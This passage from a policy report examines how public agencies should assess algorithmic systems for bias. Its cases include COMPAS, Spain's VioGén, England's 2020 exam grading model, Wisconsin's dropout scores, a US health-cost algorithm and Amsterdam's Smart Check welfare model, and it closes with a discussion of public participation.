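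Assessors must therefore state which error rate they will equalise across groups and why. If a flag leads to jail before trial, the case for equal false positive rates is strong, because a person wrongly flagged loses their liberty without a conviction. If it leads to an offer of drug treatment or help with housing, someone the system misses may lose more than someone it flags by mistake, so equal false negative rates may matter more. Equal predictive value helps judges interpret scores consistently, but it shows little about how the burden falls on people who would not have reoffended. Brazil's judiciary must stop using systems whose discriminatory bias it cannot remove, so it will have to decide which of these gaps between groups counts as bias.

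Women are rearrested less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate their risk. A court that removed sex from the score to treat men and women equally might therefore detain more women unnecessarily. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let courts use COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that takes sex into account, and accepted that this made it more accurate. It also required warnings about the tool's limits and did not allow the score to determine a sentence.

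### When the costly error is a missed risk

Spain's VioGén system, in use since 2007, is meant to protect women from violent partners and former partners. When a woman reports abuse, an officer completes a questionnaire about the violence, the aggressor and her circumstances. The system then calculates a risk level for further violence, which determines how closely police protect her. Officers may raise the level if they think it is too low.

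A false negative here can lead to a woman's death, whereas a false positive mostly takes up police time. Because homicides are also very rare compared with reports, overall accuracy is a poor measure. Suppose 100,000 women report abuse and 50 are later killed. A system that gave no one special protection would be right in 99.95% of cases. One that protected 20,000 women, including 40 of the 50, would be right in only about 80%, but it would give police a chance to prevent 40 deaths.

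Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, published an external review in 2022 with a foundation run by survivors of abuse. The interior ministry had not given Eticas access to the system, so the review relied on public data and interviews. Eticas found that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases, although the rules allow them to raise it. This could mean that the scores are usually right, but it also means that officers rarely act as a separate check. Eticas also criticised the ministry for leaving evaluation largely to people who had helped develop the system.

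In 2024 the *New York Times* examined the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. These cases do not give the system's overall error rate, because most women with low ratings were not killed. According to the ministry's own figures, about 8% of all women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm.

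The ministry has changed the system several times. In 2019 it added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, because the signs that a man will kill can differ from the signs that he will hit again. A new version, VioGén 2, started in 2025 and dropped the lowest category, which was for cases with no appreciable risk. This removes a misleading label, but it protects women only if police have enough staff to act on the higher rating.

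Overall results could also hide that the questionnaire works poorly for some women. A migrant woman may answer through an interpreter or hold back because she fears for her residence permit, and a woman in a remote village may be an hour from the nearest patrol. An assessor would compare how often the questionnaire misses risks for these women and for others, and interview survivors where there are too few cases to compare. Women who never go to the police do not appear in VioGén.

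### Do recorded arrests measure crime?

COMPAS was tested against later arrests, not later offences, and the gap between the two can differ by group. Suppose 60% of people in each of two groups commit another offence within two years. If police arrest five out of six of these offenders in the first group but only half in the second, and the rest are counted as non-offenders, the recorded base rates will be 50% and 30%. These are the base rates in the example above, but here both groups reoffend at the same rate.

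An assessor can compare arrests with victim surveys, hospital records or anonymous surveys about offending. A base rate would be more credible if several sources agreed. The gap between arrests and offences is likely to be small for homicide and large for drug possession, so assessors should examine each offence separately. If no independent source exists, the agency should describe its system as predicting arrests.

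The assessment should also answer these questions:

- What would police or judges do without the system, and would the result be fairer or more accurate?
- Who suffers from each kind of error, and how do the rates differ for combined groups such as Black women?
- Which error will the agency equalise, and what increase in the others will it accept?
- Who sets the threshold, and what must they test before changing it?
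- Where will police use the system, and did another algorithm choose those places?
- How often do officers or judges depart from the result, and do they do so more for some groups?
- Will the system's own effects enter its future data, and how will the agency correct for them?
- What finding would make the agency stop?

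## What must be assessed in schools and health care?

An assessment in education or health care must establish whether a system predicts what the service should respond to, such as a pupil's achievement or a patient's illness. Records often don't contain this, so designers choose a target they can measure, such as a school's past results or the cost of treatment. A system can predict that target accurately and still deny a university place or a nurse's help to someone who should have received it.

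### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how a statistical model then produced the grades:

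1. It took the grades that earlier pupils at the school had achieved in the subject.
2. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in previous exams than those earlier pupils.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. Exam boards set the final grade boundaries nationally, to keep overall results close to those of previous years.

In large classes, teachers' grades did not count, so an outstanding pupil at a school where nobody had recently achieved the top grade had little chance of getting it.

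Past results are a poor guide when only a few pupils take a subject, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured class size with an average that gives more weight to the smaller number:

n = 1 / (0.5/entries this year + 0.5/entries in earlier years)

If n was below 5, only the teachers' grades counted. If it was above 15, only the statistical prediction counted. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − n)/10. Suppose 8 pupils took music this year and 24 took it in the earlier years. Then n is 12, and the teachers' grades have a weight of 30%. If the teachers gave an A to 50% of the class and the model predicted 20%, 29% of the class would get an A.

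This helped schools with many small classes, because teachers' grades were higher than the model's overall. Across all A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, teachers gave an A or A* to 37.7% of entries and the model gave one to 27.6%. The table uses figures from Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

| Type of school | Entries in small classes that kept teachers' grades | Teachers' grades lowered | A or A* in 2019 | Rise under the model, in points |
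|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 8.3% | 33.8% | 43.3% | 5.4 |
| Comprehensive | 5.4% | 41.2% | 19.5% | 2.7 |
| Academy | 4.4% | 39.7% | 23.1% | 2.3 |
| Further education college | 5.9% | 45.6% | 12.3% | 1.5 |
| Sixth form college | 0.6% | 39.8% | 21.9% | 0.2 |

Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* reports an analysis by the education data group FFT that found private schools have far more subjects with few entries, such as music and modern languages. The classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades in full explain only part of the rise in A and A* grades at independent schools. Without those classes, about 47.7% of these schools' entries would still have received an A or A*. Classes between the two size thresholds, where teachers' grades counted in part, may account for some of the rest.

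The pattern by social background is less clear. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) divides pupils into thirds by how deprived their home area is.

| Pupils' home area | A or A*, teachers | A or A*, model | C or above, teachers | C or above, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived third | 31.4% | 21.0% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Middle third | 35.8% | 24.6% | 87.7% | 78.2% |
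| Least deprived third | 39.7% | 28.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

At grade C, pupils from the most deprived areas lost more points than pupils from the least deprived areas (10.4 against 8.3). At grade A, they lost slightly fewer points but a larger share of those grades (33% against 29%). Ofqual warns against firm conclusions because research suggests that teachers overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades more, so some of the larger cuts may have corrected larger errors.

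### Why the equality analysis found no bias

Ofqual published its own equality analysis on results day. It compared the gaps between groups with those of 2018 and 2019 and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The model did well on this test. The gap in A and A* grades between the least and most deprived thirds was 7.8 points in 2018, 7.6 in 2019 and 7.3 under the model.

The test used the inequality of a normal year as its baseline. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, notes that all four UK exam regulators assumed only that gaps should not widen. This is a reasonable test of whether a model makes inequality worse, but a model that exactly reproduces past inequality will always pass it.

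The class comparison also left out about 16% of A-level entries because Ofqual did not know the pupils' backgrounds. Many of these pupils were probably at independent schools, which gained most. In a later analysis of GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, Ofqual found signs that about 6,300 entries from weaker pupils of unknown background had been given too high a grade. Most of those pupils were at independent schools, according to Schools Week's *Exams 2020* (2020).

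Group averages could not reveal unfairness to individuals either. *Exam Results 2020* (MacNamara, 2020), a Cabinet Office memo written days after the results, records that an exam board's research team warned officials on 31 July that the model would disadvantage between 400 and 4,000 high-performing pupils. The government left them to the appeals process. The memo also mentions a pupil with a D in maths and an A in further maths, a harder course. Small classes are more common in further maths, so the A may have been a teacher's grade and the D a statistical one.

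MacNamara traces the problem to the education department's decision in March to prioritise preventing grade inflation. Ofqual had a good reason to adjust teachers' grades, because otherwise pupils with strict teachers would have lost out to pupils with generous ones. But the model targeted each school's spread of grades, even though university places depend on individual pupils' grades.

On 17 August Ofqual announced that pupils would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Independent schools' lead over comprehensives in A and A* grades grew from 23.8 percentage points in 2019 to 26.6 under the model and 27.7 in the final results. An assessor who compared the model only with 2019 would have missed that the most likely alternative was more unequal on this measure.

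### Wisconsin's dropout scores

The US state of Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Schools received a list of students marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk of not graduating on time. The model used test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and gender. It also used race directly, unlike the Dutch student grant score. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction says it developed the system to help educators find students who need support early.

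When the early warning system used in Wisconsin schools predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, Sankin reports. Its false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students, according to Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*.

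In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*, the reporter Todd Feathers explains that the designers deliberately accepted more false alarms, and that the system was right 97% of the time when it predicted a student would graduate. Most students graduate anyway, which makes the 97% figure less impressive. In 2022, 94% of white, 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students graduated on time, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

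A false alarm does little harm if it brings a student some extra tutoring, but it can do real harm if teachers come to expect less of that student. Students told reporters that the high-risk label was stigmatising and discouraging. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin write that it felt wrong for their skin colour to count towards the label.

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. As a result, nobody can say how often a label led to help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's results does not improve them unless someone acts, for instance by providing tutoring or money.

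Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2025) and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. This is consistent with the many false alarms, because a student marked red can be far more likely than others to drop out and still be likely to graduate. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

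They then compared the individual scores with a simpler rule that uses only a student's surroundings, such as the school and district. They argue that this rule would direct help just as efficiently, because the risk of dropping out depends heavily on where students go to school. The state could have funded support at the schools with the lowest graduation rates without labelling any child. A struggling student at a successful school might then be overlooked, so teachers would still need a way to refer individuals.

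### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known health case also concerns the choice of what to predict. US hospitals and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Without using race, the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

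*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared how ill Black and white patients were when the algorithm gave them the same score. It used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the score that triggered automatic referral, which the top 3% of patients reached, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

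The software's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a test for bias that compared them with actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers link this gap to barriers such as transport, time off work and distrust of doctors, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. As a result, the software rated patients with unmet needs as healthier than they were.

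Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the Black share of automatic referrals would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier white patients above it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. They also trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. With a target that combined cost and health, which the researchers developed with the manufacturer, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

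The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) still uses this case as its first example of harm, but the records are more than ten years old and do not show how current software behaves. Later research is more mixed. A systematic review of 63 studies, mostly simulations, by Siddique and colleagues (2024) found that some health algorithms reduced racial disparities, others increased them and some made no clear difference.

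Removing race from a model can also hurt the group this is meant to protect. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied predictions of bowel cancer among 77,836 US adults. A family history of cancer was a weaker predictor for Black participants, possibly because it was recorded less reliably. The model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

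### Women's needs in care records

When software summarises a case for the official who decides it, the summary can also leave out the person's needs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this on the records of 617 older people from a London council. Rickman made a male and a female version of each record, otherwise identical, and had several language models summarise both.

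Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasised men's physical and mental health problems more than women's, and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by sex. Councils allocate care according to need, so a milder summary could lead to a woman receiving less support, although the study did not track care decisions. Companies have since replaced both models, which date from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer ones. But a council can run the same test on any model it plans to buy, and can vary a person's ethnicity or address as well as their sex.

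### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

In 2018 Juan Manuel Urtubey, governor of the Argentine province of Salta, announced a system developed with Microsoft to predict teenage pregnancy. He said on television that it could identify a girl by name and address five or six years in advance, and that she would be 86% "predestined" to become pregnant. The data came from surveys in poor districts of the provincial capital and included age, ethnicity, disability and whether the home had hot water.

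The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined the published method and found three serious faults. The designers had tested the model on near-copies of its training records, which made it look more accurate than it was. The surveys probably missed many pregnancies, because families may hide them. And the data showed whether a girl was or had been pregnant at the time of the survey, so they could not support a forecast for several years later.

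Better data would not have settled whether the province should have been predicting which girls would become mothers. The system left out the boys and men involved, some of whom may have committed abuse. Because the surveys covered poor districts, it could not flag girls in wealthy ones. To put the duty to change on public services, the province could instead have predicted which schools would lack sex education or which clinics would run out of contraceptives.

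The provincial government defended the project as a way to identify at-risk girls early and help them before they became pregnant or left school. Concentrating on poor districts also makes some sense if pregnancy rates are higher and services worse there. But this defence depends on what help the girls received, and the province never published an evaluation. A list of names and addresses also exposes girls to stigma and unwanted visits. Offering help to every family in a district would largely avoid these harms.

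### Questions for the assessor

1. **What is the service for, and what does the system predict?** The agency should write down both and ask pupils or patients whether they match, as a participatory assessment designed for NHS data would allow.
2. **Who scores low on the target for reasons other than need or merit?** The assessor should compare it with an independent measure, such as diagnoses, by sex, race, income and area.
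3. **What would count as a fair result?** If the standard is last year's gap, the agency should explain why that gap is acceptable.
4. **Whom does the comparison leave out?** People with missing data or special treatment under the rules need their own line in the table.
5. **Which individual results look absurd?** Someone who knows the service should look for them before the agency releases any decisions.
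6. **What help follows a prediction?** The agency should fund it in advance and record who receives it.
7. **Would a simpler rule work as well?** Support for a whole school or district may reach the same people without labelling them.
8. **Whose conduct does the system leave unexamined?** The answer may be an institution that could solve the problem more easily than the people it scores.

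## What happened when welfare agencies tested for fairness?

Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud model for bias and corrected what it found, but a different bias appeared when the model screened real applications in 2023. The city dropped the model. Few agencies have tested so thoroughly or let outsiders check the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems governments use in employment and welfare.

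### The childcare scandal and Rotterdam

Amsterdam's officials wanted to avoid another childcare benefits scandal. Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefits fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. The tax authority had chosen some of the parents with a model that used income and Dutch nationality. Amnesty International (2023) holds that a discriminatory algorithm contributed to the scandal, though it remains unclear how much of the harm the algorithm caused.

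From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used its own model to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. The consultancy Accenture, which helped to build the model, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

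Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model and the data behind it. Its journalists made copies of the real records, gave everyone within a copy the same chosen traits, and compared how many people in each copy scored as high risk.

| Groups compared | How many times as likely to be high risk |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 |
| People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch | 2.2 |
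| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 |

The last two rows compare opposite extremes, so they should show larger gaps. All four rows show differences in how often the model selected people, not in how often it was wrong. Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of its past investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether the mothers the model flagged had broken rules more or less often than other people. Age influenced the score more than any other input, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample.

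Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not. By the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection. If that means it was right about 32% of the time, roughly two in three of the people it flagged had broken no rule.

Rotterdam had written code to check whether groups such as women were over-represented among the high scores, but never ran it. The city says other internal assessments later found bias it could not remove. It suspended the model in 2021.

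### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to protect people from debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

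The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used an explainable boosting machine, which lets officials see how much each input adds to a score. Smart Check marked any application with a score above 0.56 as worth investigating. The 15 inputs included earlier benefits or applications, income, assets, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Austria's public employment service, by contrast, used gender and care obligations directly in an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers.

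The safeguards covered nearly everything the assessment methods recommend. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, lists a DPIA, the FRAIA discussion method and a separate AI impact assessment. One official would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would decide. Staff were trained not to trust the model too readily. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

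### The first bias test

In May 2022 Amsterdam ran the first version of its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
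| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.5 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.8 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.7 |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the third measure, the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the second because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. As with the risk scores used in US courts, the measures conflict when the groups have different underlying rates of problems. No model could then equalise all four unless it never wrongly flagged anyone.

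The city's measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate in the last row, but it makes the gap between the groups look smaller. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants had applications worth investigating, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was not worth investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. The 60% and 47% estimates may be unreliable, since the city admitted that officials could interpret "worth investigating" differently.

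The model wrongly flagged applicants of non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### How reweighting works

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out the standard formula:

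w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The top line is the share of cases that would be in this group and have this outcome if the two were unrelated. The bottom line is the actual share. Suppose 40% of past cases come from a group, 30% are positive (worth investigating), and 18% are both.

| Cases | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, positive | 12% | 18% | 0.67 |
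| Group, negative | 28% | 22% | 1.27 |
| Others, positive | 18% | 12% | 1.50 |
| Others, negative | 42% | 48% | 0.88 |

Before reweighting, 45% of the group's cases and 20% of other people's are positive. With the weights, both figures are 30%, so the model is less likely to associate the group's characteristics with a problem. Reweighting doesn't change the recorded outcome of any case.

Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern. The city gave less weight to applicants of non-Western nationality whose applications had been worth investigating, and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. Lighthouse Reports describes the direction of the weights but not the formula, so the city may have used a variant of the standard method.

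On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city had not looked for bias against parents.

Ionescu and colleagues tested the standard method on 3,000 sets of simulated data, with health care in mind. Part of the apparent gain in fairness came from missing more ill people in the group with more illness. When that group was a minority, this accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. In fraud detection, a missed case spares someone an investigation, so the method instead harms the group with less recorded fraud, because the model flags more of its members. In one of the simulated settings, reweighting raised the share flagged in a small, low-risk group from 4.7%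 to 6.4%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would not notice the increase.

### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The first model had the opposite gender and nationality biases. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged by Smart Check.

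The model was also no better than caseworkers at detecting problems, although internal tests had suggested it would be 20% more accurate. In the pilot it sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and investigators found a problem about as often as before. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the gaps between groups might have remained.

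The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research about the city, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. More published evidence supports the journalists' account, including code and group results. The city produced the group results by running the journalists' tests on its own records, which data protection law prevented it from sharing. But it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

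The disagreement about bias may be partly about sample size. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women (11%) and 72 of the men (9%). The model would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often, but the gap of two percentage points has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A statistician could fairly call the result inconclusive even if a journalist had fairly reported that women fared worse.

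### Why the balance did not last

Reweighting makes group membership statistically independent of the outcome only in the data used to calculate the weights. Amsterdam's data came from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. A model that treats two groups equally in suspicious cases can still treat them unequally in ordinary ones.

Smart Check also had no information about nationality, so the correction had to work through other inputs. Suppose the model flags applicants with several past addresses, and in the old data 20% of honest applicants in both the Dutch and non-Dutch groups had several. If rising rents then force more young Dutch people to move often, the figure for honest Dutch applicants might reach 30%, and the unchanged model would wrongly flag them more often than non-Dutch applicants.

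The correction can also go too far. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting usually narrowed the gaps without reversing them. But in one setting, a decision tree (a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions) missed cases almost equally often in both groups before the correction, and reweighting created a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction. Nobody has established which of these causes explains the reversal in Amsterdam, or what part chance played. An agency could guard against all of them by testing the corrected model on a random sample of recent applications, with no consequences for applicants, before it goes live.

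### The Participation Council's objections

The people whom Smart Check would score had a formal voice in the project through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021 and held two more meetings with the city. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, it advised the city to stop.

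The council had three main objections. The model used year of birth at the time, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

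Officials acted on the first objection by removing age and other variables that might discriminate. The second objection was that they should not use personal data for this purpose at all. They did not answer it, but took more care to show that they used the data responsibly. They later entered the model in the public register, but the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

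Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved. He told reporters there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. The childcare scandal had given the members reason for distrust, and their warning about discrimination proved reasonable. But de Koning's team could point out that the existing process was biased too. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, agreed and said the council had always said so.

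The city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council on 12 December 2023, shortly after the pilot ended (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no evidence that the two decisions were connected. The rules bar former members of the Participation Council from joining the newer Advisory Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), so the people who had studied Smart Check cannot serve on it.

### Did the safeguards work?

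Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. The city had made it a condition for continuing that the model did not discriminate, and could not be certain of this. De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. The elected council backed the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

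On one reading, Amsterdam's safeguards worked. The city measured bias in live use, gave the result to someone with the authority to act on it, and stopped using the model within months, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years. Amsterdam's openness also allowed journalists to find the bias against parents, which the city's own tests had missed.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on the project, takes the opposite view. In a letter to officials, de Zwart warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that even correcting for that might fail migrant women in certain postcodes. De Zwart's more basic objection was that the city should not judge applicants by what other people had done. A bias test cannot resolve that objection, because it is premised on some version of the model being acceptable. De Zwart suggested the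 city could instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The order of events supports de Zwart on one point. The Participation Council objected to the purpose of the model in March 2022, but the city carried on for 20 months, stopping only after a pilot on real people produced bad results. The FRAIA method includes a question about whether an algorithm is necessary, so officials had a chance to abandon the idea earlier. But the people who could have answered no wanted to build the model, and the Participation Council could only advise.

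Ending Smart Check did not make the process fair. Amsterdam dropped the model because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, but the caseworkers who took over screening again could not meet that standard either. The city's own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, calls the return to caseworkers a decision in its own right. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

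### France's different standard

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. When it built the current version, it did count how many of the highest scores would go to lone parents, and it went ahead despite a large imbalance.

CNAF's explanation is that lone parents have more overpayments. If lone parents are still 16% of recipients, they are about twice as likely as other households to have long-running overpayments, according to CNAF's figures, but about five times as likely to be in the top 1% of scores. Selecting only the people with the highest scores can widen a gap like this even if every score is accurate.

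This result would have failed by Amsterdam's measure. If inspectors found nothing wrong equally often in both groups, lone parents would be about five times as likely as other households to be checked needlessly. Amsterdam had considered a ratio of 1.3 between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants serious enough to correct.

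## Why is public participation hard to build in?

Public participation is hard to build in because agencies usually ask for people's views after making the main decisions, and rarely have to act on the answers. The people most at risk may also not know the system exists, or may be afraid to criticise the office that pays their benefits.

### From a leaflet to a veto

Participation can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to having the power to stop a project. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts the possibilities into eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result, using examples from US programmes for poor neighbourhoods.

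On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people over or correct their behaviour. Informing, consultation and placation let people hear and speak, but officials still decide. Citizens share power in a partnership, hold most of it under delegated power and run the programme under citizen control.

Suppose a city wants to score housing benefit claims and send inspectors to the households with the highest scores.

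| Level | Arnstein's rung | What claimants could do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Informing | Read a letter about the score, the data it uses and how to appeal | The city |
| Consulting | Consultation | Comment on a draft assessment | The city |
| Deciding jointly | Partnership | Negotiate the variables, the threshold and the remedies on a joint board | The city and claimants together |
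| Holding a veto | Delegated power | Refuse the score, or approve it on conditions | The city needs the claimants' agreement |

Placation falls between consulting and deciding jointly. The city might give two claimants seats on a board of 11, where officials could easily outvote them. In Philadelphia in the late 1960s, a residents' organisation had five of the 11 seats on a planning board. It had more power from a rule that the city's planning agency could not send a plan to the elected council, which had the final say, until the residents had reviewed it and both sides had settled their differences.

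The International Association for Public Participation accepts that any level of participation may be legitimate, depending on the aims, the time available and the stakes, as Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues explain in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (2025). Informing people is enough if a city only rewords a letter, but not if it plans to choose whose homes to inspect. The city should say which level it is offering before inviting people, so they can decide whether to give up an evening.

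### Hearing about the system too late

A claimant whose payment is late usually sees the delay but not the score that caused it. Community organisers also struggle to tell which public systems use algorithms, a problem that *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) calls a "crisis of legibility". The toolkit explains the kinds of system in plain language and helps groups question them. A public register also helps, but few claimants will read one. An agency could add a notice to the letters it already sends and ask advice centres and food banks to explain it.

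People also need to know their options. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers gave small playgrounds high priority without knowing that free health insurance might be available instead. A survey on whether a benefits score should include age would similarly leave out the option of having no score.

Agencies often consult after they have bought the system, or consult the wrong people beforehand. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began scoring families reported to its child welfare hotline for suspected maltreatment. The county states in its documents that "community engagement has been a priority". *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds that the outsiders named in these documents are service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, while the families appear only as data subjects. The paper argues that procurement closed off their participation.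 Advocacy groups may have spoken for some families, and the county may not have recorded every conversation, but the documents do not show that it considered the concerns researchers had documented with affected families.

Seattle guards against late consultation by requiring city departments to get the elected council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) report in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* that a working group assesses how each request would affect civil liberties. At least five of the group's seven members must represent organisations that serve communities historically subject to disproportionate surveillance.

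Trade secrecy can leave people with little to comment on. ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions, wants exceptions for trade secrets read narrowly, with agencies publishing the fullest possible version of each fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Before signing a contract, an agency could require the vendor to let an independent expert chosen by claimants inspect the model in confidence. Claimants can also judge much about a system without seeing its code if they know what data it uses, what a high score leads to and how often the system is wrong.

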